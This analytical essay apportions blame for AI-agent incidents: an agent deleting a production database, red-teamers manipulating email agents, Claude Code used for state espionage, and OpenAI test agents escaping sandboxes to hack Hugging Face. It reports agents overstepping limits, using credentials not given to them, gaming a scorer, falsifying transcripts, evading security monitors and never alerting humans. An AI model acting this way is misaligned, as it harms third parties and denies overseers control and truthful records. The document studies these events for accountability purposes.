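Anthropic trained the model, so it had the most influence over whether the agent would guess or stop to ask, and whether the agent would use a password nobody had given it. Anthropic could foresee that a coding agent would sometimes overstep, though it knew nothing about the token or the backups. To judge whether Anthropic was negligent, one would need to know how often the model behaves like this and what Anthropic did when it found out, since one bad outcome isn't enough to show negligence. Crane left the model's part in the accident for a later post.

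Railway had the last chance to stop the deletion. The company waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person deleted through its dashboard, but it erased the volume immediately when a program sent the same request. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had always depended on Railway carrying out their requests. That policy is reasonable for scripts, because developers decide in advance what they will do, but Crane says that Railway had advertised a service for connecting AI agents to its platform only the day before the deletion. Railway may also have had an earlier warning. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer called johanstivenrengifo complained on Railway's forum that the company's built-in agent had deleted a database volume while investigating a connection error, though nobody seems to have verified this.

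Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The speed of the change suggests that the precaution was easy to add, but it doesn't prove that Railway was negligent not to have it earlier. Courts in the United States generally won't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, because that might discourage companies from making repairs.

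No court has divided up the blame. Railway and PocketOS probably deserve the most, since either could easily have made the deletion harmless, Railway by delaying it and PocketOS by keeping a second copy of its data. Cursor's share depends on what its guardrails were supposed to catch, and Anthropic's is the hardest to estimate.

### What is wrong with "the user wielded the tool"

Crane had less control over the deletion than a person has over a hammer. He had the agent working on a routine task in staging. He didn't choose the volume, the token or the command, and he says he didn't know that the token could delete anything. He is partly to blame, but more for leaving the token where the agent could find it than for using the agent badly.

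A defender of the tool view of risk could say that the agent malfunctioned, since it did its job badly and a faulty script could also have deleted the wrong volume. Railway presents the 48-hour delay as protection against both a runaway script and an overeager agent.

This is fair, but thinking of the agent as a faulty tool would have led to the wrong precautions. The obvious precaution is to use a faulty tool where mistakes are harmless, and PocketOS did this by having the agent work in staging. The precaution failed because the agent, unlike a faulty drill, could look for access to other systems. It went looking for a token and found one that also worked on the live system.

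People who work with agents already seem undecided about whether they are just tools. Lemkin, the customer in the Replit case, wrote that he understood Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool". In the same post he complained that it ignored all his orders, a complaint people don't make about ordinary tools. Railway's documentation describes a command for deleting files from a volume, which won't run if an AI agent calls it, so a human has to run it. The rule covers individual files and wouldn't have saved PocketOS's volume, but it would make no sense if an agent were only an instrument of the person using it.

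### When a stranger gives the orders

Nobody asked for the deletion at PocketOS, but an agent can also do harm by following instructions from someone other than its owner. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this with six agents on OpenClaw, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could send email, chat on the messaging service Discord and run commands on its own virtual machine. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

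In one case, a researcher called Natalie told an agent called Ash a secret, a fictional password, and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash couldn't delete single emails. When Natalie kept pressing, it eventually offered to reset its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and checked with her again before going ahead. Ash wiped the email set-up on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox, where Ash's owner found it. The owner, who had never asked for any of this, told Ash that it had broken his toy, and he had to reinstall everything.

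The paper describes 11 cases of this sort. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give a researcher a social security number, then disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. When a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash detected the impersonation in the existing conversation because the account's ID number hadn't changed. But when he opened a new private conversation under the same name, Ash followed his orders to delete its own memory and instruction files.

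The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender of an email, and another wouldn't alter bank details in its owner's mailbox. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and didn't try to measure how often it happens. They also gave the agents unrestricted access to their machines, on software that was still buggy. The study shows that these failures can happen, but it provides little evidence about how a carefully configured agent would do.

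They ask whether the fault in the email case lies with Natalie, Ash, the developers of OpenClaw, the company that trained the model, or the owner who set no access controls. They don't answer, but conclude that under current designs nobody can clearly attribute responsibility or enforce it.

The first half of that conclusion seems too strong. Natalie pushed for the reset and approved it more than once. She was running an experiment, but a stranger who did the same to someone's working email would be the first person to blame. The owner would share the blame for giving an agent so much power without controlling who could command it. The developers are harder to excuse than they may seem, because the weakness is well known. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email in the same stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which to obey.

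Enforcement is a problem because the stranger may be anonymous. The case also doesn't fit the usual idea of misuse, in which the person holding the tool does something bad with it. Natalie only wrote to Ash, and didn't own it or control its machine.

### Contracts that leave the customer to pay

A contract may already have settled who pays, regardless of who is to blame. An AI supplier's terms can make a business customer solely responsible for how it uses the system and for whatever the system does on its behalf. The terms can also cap the supplier's liability, often at an amount tied to what the customer has paid, and include an indemnity, which requires the customer to cover the supplier's costs if someone else sues.

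Suppose a small firm pays $500 a year for a coding agent, and the agent destroys records worth $40,000 because one of the supplier's guardrails was broken. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, the firm can recover $500 at most. If the contract also makes the firm solely responsible for the agent's actions, the firm may recover nothing. These terms can make the customer a moral crumple zone that pays for a mistake it couldn't have seen or fixed. They don't change who caused the loss or who deserves the blame.

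Suppliers have a reasonable argument for such terms. They can't know whether a customer will use an agent on a hobby project or on the only copy of its accounts. If they had to insure every customer against the worst case, they would have to charge everyone far more. The customer knows what its data is worth and can make backups. But the customer can't retrain the model or repair the guardrail, and a supplier that never pays for accidents has less reason to make those fixes.

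Courts in many countries can refuse to enforce such terms if they are grossly unfair, especially against consumers, and a company that relies on a contract has to produce it. Air Canada told the Civil Resolution Tribunal that the conditions of its tariff protected it, but it didn't submit the relevant part. Rivers rejected the defence for that reason and didn't have to decide whether the conditions would have protected the airline.

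A contract also generally binds only the parties who agreed to it. If Air Canada had bought its chatbot from a supplier on terms like these, Moffatt could still have sued the airline. Air Canada would have had to pay him and might not have been able to recover the money from the supplier.

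## A spying campaign run through Claude in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed people using Claude Code, its agent for writing and running code, to break into other organisations' computers. Over the next ten days, it traced the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. Almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November.

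Anthropic calls the hackers GTG-1002 and blames a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group went after roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people kept the main decisions:

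| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Which organisations to attack |
| Finding a way in | Surveyed several targets at once and looked for weaknesses | Whether to go from looking to breaking in |
| Moving through a network | Collected login details and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, and whether to enter the most sensitive systems |
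| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to spies | What to take and keep |

In one example, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. A shorter Anthropic post with the same title mentions perhaps four to six critical human decisions per hacking campaign.

The 80 to 90% figure is less exact than it looks. Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, and didn't define a unit of work. The full report applies the figure to tactical work, but the shorter post applies it to the whole campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that humans built the scaffolding that passed tasks to Claude and that this was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still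 required a ton of human work*. If that work counts as part of the campaign, the human share is higher.

### What the developer still answers for

This is an easy case for the tool view of responsibility. The operators picked the victims, approved the break-ins and kept the stolen data. They would be just as much to blame if they had hired burglars. They didn't choose every password that Claude tried, but they had told it to break in. GTG-1002 got the kind of thing it asked for, unlike Heyneman, whose agent in Davos went beyond what he had authorised.

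Cases like this are *human-directed misuse*, in which a person sets a harmful goal and an AI system works towards it. A case belongs in this category because a person chose the goal, even if that person takes very few of the steps.

Knowing whom to blame is of little help to the victims, because people who spy for a foreign state are unlikely to appear in court. The victims might reasonably ask what Anthropic owed them.

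Anthropic had good reason to foresee this kind of misuse, since its August 2025 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, had described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code. Anthropic also had a better view of the campaign than any victim did. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argues that the opening stages took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the targets' security teams couldn't see them. This is a slight overstatement, since Claude was scanning the targets' own networks and they might have noticed. But each target could see at most its own part of the campaign, and only Anthropic was in a position to connect the attacks on all 30.

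The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) treated Anthropic mainly as a witness, asking it to testify because of its "central role" in detecting and disrupting the activity. According to Lee, Anthropic caught the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, which he considers fast, but the attackers could use Claude during that time.

Anthropic says it keeps releasing models that people can misuse like this because the same abilities help defenders, and notes that its own investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence. This is a decent argument for releasing the model, but it doesn't settle how closely Anthropic should watch what customers do with it. Even with good reasons to release a model, the company should still notice obvious signs of misuse.

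Calling Anthropic negligent would require knowing whether it could have caught the campaign sooner, and how many honest security testers it would have blocked by doing so. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its detection of malicious requests and began developing early-warning systems for autonomous attacks. Like Railway's 48-hour delay, these changes don't prove negligence.

### Why "misuse" says too little

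The campaign was misuse, which the tool view of risk allows for, but someone who had prepared for the misuse of an ordinary tool would not have been prepared for it.

The work in this campaign reached Claude in parts, and no single part had to reveal the purpose of the whole, so looking for people who ask for something harmful could miss it. Logan Graham of Anthropic told the House hearing in December 2025 that the components "individually looked benign" but together formed a broad pattern of misuse, Lee reports. Checking whether a password works is an ordinary job in computer security, so a guardrail that evaluates each action separately may not block it.

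The number of people involved also matters. Claude worked on several targets in parallel, whereas a burglar with a crowbar can only be in one house at a time. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published this as thousands *per second* and corrected it the next day, but the wrong figure still appears in Lee's account of the hearing.) Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. The shortage of skilled hackers is one limit on how much spying a state can do. Another is that everyone recruited must be willing to take part and keep quiet.

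Claude's mistakes made it a less useful tool for the operators, which was better for the victims. Anthropic says that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which used up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save them.

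### The dispute over Claude's autonomy

Several security researchers didn't believe Claude had done so much. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time while everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips".

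Tentler's question conflates the share of the work that Claude did with how often that work succeeded. Anthropic's figure measures only the first. An agent can do nearly all of the work and fail at most of it, and most of these attacks did fail. Still, an agent has to be fairly reliable to run for hours without help, and Tentler's experience with the models gave him reason to doubt they were that reliable.

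Others doubted that the campaign was new. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers weren't inventing anything, and Ars Technica compared Claude to Metasploit, a hacking tool that has been around for decades without making attacks much more severe. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available software, but thinks that having an agent choose and combine these programs was new.

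The low success rate doesn't show whether Claude made the attackers more effective. SC Media estimated the rate at roughly 10 to 17% by guessing what "a handful" meant, and pointed out that either good defences or a weak method could explain it. If each attempt takes an operator only a few minutes, the method can be worth using even when most attempts fail. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the same people would have got into more organisations by hand.

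The thin evidence is a more serious problem. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that let defenders check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. It also didn't answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information, according to the site's article *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which competes with Anthropic, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic benefits from looking vigilant and from having a model that sounds powerful, though most companies wouldn't choose to advertise that spies had used their product.

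Klein replied in his CyberScoop interview that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. The indicators help those organisations defend themselves, but even publishing them wouldn't resolve the argument about autonomy, because a network address can show that somebody broke in but not whether a person or Claude did the work. To judge that, outsiders would need records that Anthropic holds and controls access to, including the prompts, the failures and how often humans had to step in. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked for this kind of evidence.

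Klein also conceded that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and that Claude waited for a human to review its survey of a target before it started testing for weaknesses. The House committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", which seems about right.

If Claude really did only half of the work, the operators would be just as responsible, and each part would have looked just as harmless on its own. But Claude would have replaced fewer people, so the worry about scale would be weaker.

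The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein pointed to overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and to targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested they wanted to be seen. Her suggestion is speculation, and it makes little difference to the question of responsibility, because people gave the orders on any of these accounts.

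### Later campaigns

In June 2026, Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year. They scored each account for risk, and GTG-1002 got the maximum of 100, though it had used only 30 recognised attack techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores. They conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because of how it got an agent to chain the techniques together.

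The score partly builds in this conclusion because it gives extra points for using agentic coding tools. But that can't explain much of the difference, since 80% of the accounts used Claude Code. GTG-1002 also looks unusual in the study because only 54 of the 832 used AI to move through a network after breaking in. On the disputed question of autonomy, Guru and colleagues say that Claude adapted when it encountered unexpected systems, and that a person directed the final download of the data. This account is more specific than the original report, but it comes from the same company.

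By September 2026, Anthropic thought the method had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can now download similar scaffolding. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group it links to Russian intelligence, whose AI agents rewrote its malware whenever security software detected it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations and had 13 unsupervised agents collecting material from websites on a schedule. This still counts as human-directed misuse because people had decided what the agents should collect, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

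In another case, a French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14. The activist used stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use an AI model and charge the use to the key's owner. The activity therefore appeared to come from the keys' owners, and anyone who assumed that the account holder was the user would have blamed one of the victims.

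Anthropic published indicators for several of these cases, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint. Microsoft had separately reported on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that the Russian group used, though this supports the account of the method more than that of AI's contribution. Anthropic picked the most notable cases and can only report misuse it catches, so these cases don't show how common such campaigns are.

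In the cyber cases, people mostly still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" because a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Automated operations can also have very little effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anybody seems to have read them.

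## How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when about 700 of the agents taking the test broke into Hugging Face's servers, mostly to find out how the test was marked. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face, whereas people had chosen the targets in the campaigns that Anthropic described.

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the first warning signs in the spring to 20 July, when the company discovered its own part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July. Two of the researchers are from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one is from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

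### The test

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions said an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using its models for hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

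Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI connected the sandboxes to Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and downloads new ones. Every agent could therefore reach a service with internet access.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has stronger safeguards. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI hadn't built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour or trained it to comply with every request.

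### The warnings

The agents first passed messages during training. On 12 May, an agent needed a file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. Others found such notes the next day and began writing their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the notes. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.

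On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security alert followed on 27 June. The staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued.

A week later, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken administrator control, and they took the service offline. They rebuilt it, fixed the weakness they knew about and withdrew the login details the sandboxes had shared. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

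According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. But one team had noticed it in late May, and the staff who handled the June alert had also seen it. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, nobody connected these observations.

Given what those leaders knew, the repair was sensible, and it would have been enough for a faulty tool. But the agents had found the first weakness by looking for one, and once OpenAI put them back in the repaired environment, they could look for another. Just after midnight on 8 July, they reached the internet by a different route.

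### The attack

These were the main events between the restart and OpenAI's public admission:

| July | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Reached the internet and started a new message board | |
| 9 | Took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service | |
| 10 | Found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed online, and shared them | |
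| 11 | Extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server early in the morning and ran their own commands on one that afternoon | |
| 12 | Gained administrator-level access to groups of Hugging Face servers | |
| 13 | Copied private source code and regained control of Artifactory | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 | | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to check whether the attack had affected its own data |
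| 19 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the test |
| 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly |

On 17 July, OpenAI thought it might be one of the victims. It learned otherwise when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

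Nobody has publicly explained why the attack slowed before Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. The remaining agents still copied Hugging Face's source code the following night.

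### Why the agents wanted to get in

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models seemed "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the attackers were more interested in how the automated scorer worked than in the answers.

By then the agents didn't need the answers, because within hours of starting the new message board they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some of them had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent got its flag, so they wanted to make a flag they had got by cheating look legitimate. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other agents' runs, or something else that would show them how the scorer made its decision.

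The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, confirms that the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

The evidence about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the text that a model writes while it works out what to do. This is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's "confession" because these agents wrote it before they acted. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the model found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. The scorer was the main interest for about 60%, and solutions or records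 for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check this classification closely, and they say the two motives are often hard to separate because a record of another run might contain a solution as well as clues about the scorer.

In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat, but the difference between the accounts matters for preventing a repeat. If the agents' only goal had been to get answers, they might have stopped once they had the flags.

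### Tasks that nobody had solved

Most of the agents that looked for help were stuck. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. That is more than the share of tasks that no model had solved, so either the estimate is too high or models had passed some of the impossible tasks by other means, which a scorer that checked only the flag would have allowed.

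The agents rarely gave up, and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to end up on the message board. OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded this sort of persistence. During training, an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software got access to the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often over one of the research model's training runs.

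### The agents that held back

Many agents attacked Hugging Face after writing that doing so was outside their task. One explained its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back, at least in part. One saw that another had uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face and decided to keep away. Another agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It chose to do neither, but kept using credentials it had no right to.

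A third agent, which had gained access to an email account, asked on the message board whether it should write to a researcher and request a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent had the same name on the board as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so it evidently objected more to a misleading email than to a break-in.

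It isn't clear how many agents refused. Roughly 500 of those on the message board took no part in the attack, but some had stopped running before it began. The 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started are a better guide, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

No agent told a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts they had and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach anybody, though they didn't look for one. Agents in the same test had overcome much harder obstacles.

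### Coordination

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found the message board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. By the end of 13 July, the agents on the board had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. It had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking for ideas. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task arrived with a far larger budget, so it could work for longer. The first agent sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research.

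The newcomer began managing other agents. It sent them hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and they often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that began with the newcomer.

The agents also made rules for sharing resources. One agent could own a piece of work, and others could ask for a hold or veto a plan. After an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name, some began to add cryptographic signatures to their messages so others could check who had sent them. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

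Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. An experiment might crash the agent that ran it, or destroy software the agent needed to finish its task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer got permission to proceed on the condition that it accept "permadeath". Another announced its experiment and never posted again. Within minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

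Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, so volunteering was less of a self-sacrifice than it looks. They had already seen their flag by cheating and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run because it thought its own chances were perhaps already near zero. The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting, because the risk to its score was too high.

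This explains only some of the cooperation. Agents regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some wrote that they were doing so to help their "peers". OpenAI thinks this behavior came from how it trained the models. It had taught them to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases they learned to do so without it.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't see what the scorer does next, but it can arrange for the other agents to find out. But the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the cooperation was useful and how much was a distraction.

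The benefit of having many agents is clearer in the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that found the credentials also found a way to extract secrets from a server. A different agent was the first to run commands there, and hundreds of others then spread the attack through the company's systems. A lone agent might have got in, but it couldn't have worked on so many parts of the system at once.

### Escape

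The agents were supposed to stay inside their own sandboxes, cut off from each other and from the internet. They got around both restrictions through Artifactory and then entered other companies' computers. The models kept running on OpenAI's machines, but they escaped in the sense that they could act on systems OpenAI had meant to keep out of their reach.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 servers that process data for the live service and took complete control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the staff messaging system. They also submitted a change to Hugging Face's code, which never went into the product.

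The incident also affected other organisations. The agents used the application they had taken over on Modal as a base for the attack, although Modal says its own platform was not compromised. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

Agents then targeted OpenAI again. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. Agents took control of a research cluster that day and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products.

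This activity inside OpenAI set off the alert on 19 July. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and OpenAI hadn't noticed that its own agents were behind it.

### Concealment

Many agents showed an interest in changing the record of their actions because they believed the scorer would read it. This interest was clear in at least 20% of the transcripts the investigators had, and some looser counts put the share at about 50%. In at least 96 of some 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), agents succeeded in places, so the record shows an action or a result that differs from what really happened. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of whether the record could be changed, and no agent that had used a false record to pass its task.

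The agents also tried to get past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. They wrote much less about deceiving people. The strongest examples are descriptions that made malicious changes to Hugging Face's files sound routine, such as one that presented an attack as a temporary diagnostic test.

The agents openly discussed their plans and the deception in their chains of thought, which others might read. An agent trying to hide from OpenAI would hardly have done this. Wijk and colleagues add that their searches could have missed rarer or better-hidden attempts.

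OpenAI seems to contradict the 7% figure, saying that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But the transcripts with false entries came from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues say these were the real transcripts, not the copies inside the sandbox that agents sometimes edited to no effect.

In both accounts, no agent is known to have changed or deleted an entry after the system recorded it. In the altered transcripts, the agent had interfered earlier, so the content was already false when the system recorded it. If OpenAI means only that nobody edited its logs, the two accounts do not conflict.

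If OpenAI means that its monitors would have seen a true account of every action, the two statements are compatible only if the monitors use some other record. OpenAI doesn't say which logs it means. Wijk and colleagues guess that a scoring model, had OpenAI used one, would have read transcripts like theirs. If they are right, OpenAI's statement, read this way, is too strong.

The practical danger was limited in this case because an agent had to prepare the deception first, and its transcript showed both the preparations and its reasoning. Someone reading the whole run could have seen the deception coming, though the falsified step would have misled anyone who looked only at that.

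### What six days could establish

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first visit they had only about 280 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, which turned out to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They pointed out the gap, and OpenAI eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts that cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. They learned only on the last visit that agents had falsified their records.

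OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's conduct. The investigators therefore didn't examine the messages in May, the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July, the quality of the safeguards or how staff responded to the warnings. OpenAI is the only source for the decisions it made on 27 June and 7 July.

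OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't public. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that they note anything else it removed that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

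The investigation's largest weakness may be that it relied on AI agents for most of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. That was far more than three people could read, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that a disguised attack on Hugging Face's code was malicious. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents doing the analysis were lying, but aren't confident they would have caught it.

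These limits matter less for the size of the message board and the damage at Hugging Face, which several organisations could check against physical records. The claims about motive, and about how rarely agents tried to deceive people, depend much more on an AI model's interpretation of other models' reasoning.

### What people decided and what the agents did

OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user. In the PocketOS case, four companies could blame each other, but here OpenAI made most of the important decisions. Others contributed, since the agents relied on unknown flaws in Artifactory and Hugging Face's software, and on credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. None of these contributors had a warning like the one OpenAI got on 5 July.

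OpenAI connected every sandbox to a shared service that had access to the internet. It gave persistent agents tasks that some of them couldn't solve, large budgets to keep trying, and fewer safeguards than its customers' agents have. OpenAI had a reason for each of these choices, and the test might have been harmless if it had made even one of them differently. The restart on 7 July was necessary for the attack, because the agents that carried it out began work after it.

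The 27 June decision to let the earlier run continue looks worse but is harder to connect to the harm. The attack came from later agents, which started with an empty message board. Stopping the earlier run would have protected Hugging Face only if OpenAI had then delayed the restart until it understood why agents were passing messages and breaking into its systems. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

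None of these decisions was a decision to attack anyone. An ordinary program in the same sandbox, with the same flaws around it, would have done Hugging Face no harm. When such a program can't complete its task, it stops with an error or keeps running until somebody shuts it down. For the attack to happen, agents had to search for a way out, search again after OpenAI had closed the first one, use strangers' credentials and pass on what they found. They also had to carry on after writing that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

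The falsified transcripts were meant for a scorer that never read them, and the break-in would probably have gone much the same way without them.

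## The dispute over calling the agents rogue

Headlines soon said that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue". People who agreed about most of the facts began to argue about the phrase, which they were using in at least four ways.

Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, thought it was wrong to call the agents rogue because the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Olle Häggström quotes Buckley in *Going rogue* and disagrees with him. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means malicious goals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) accepts the term because no human knew of the break-in or approved it. Samuel Hammond, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, keeps "rogue AI"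 for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, but OpenAI's models never left the company's servers.

The agents were rogue under two of these definitions but not the other two, so critics and defenders of the word can both be right about what happened. They mainly disagree about what the word leads people to believe. Critics fear that people will blame the machine and forget the company, while defenders fear that without the word people will conclude there is nothing to worry about.

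### The case against agent language

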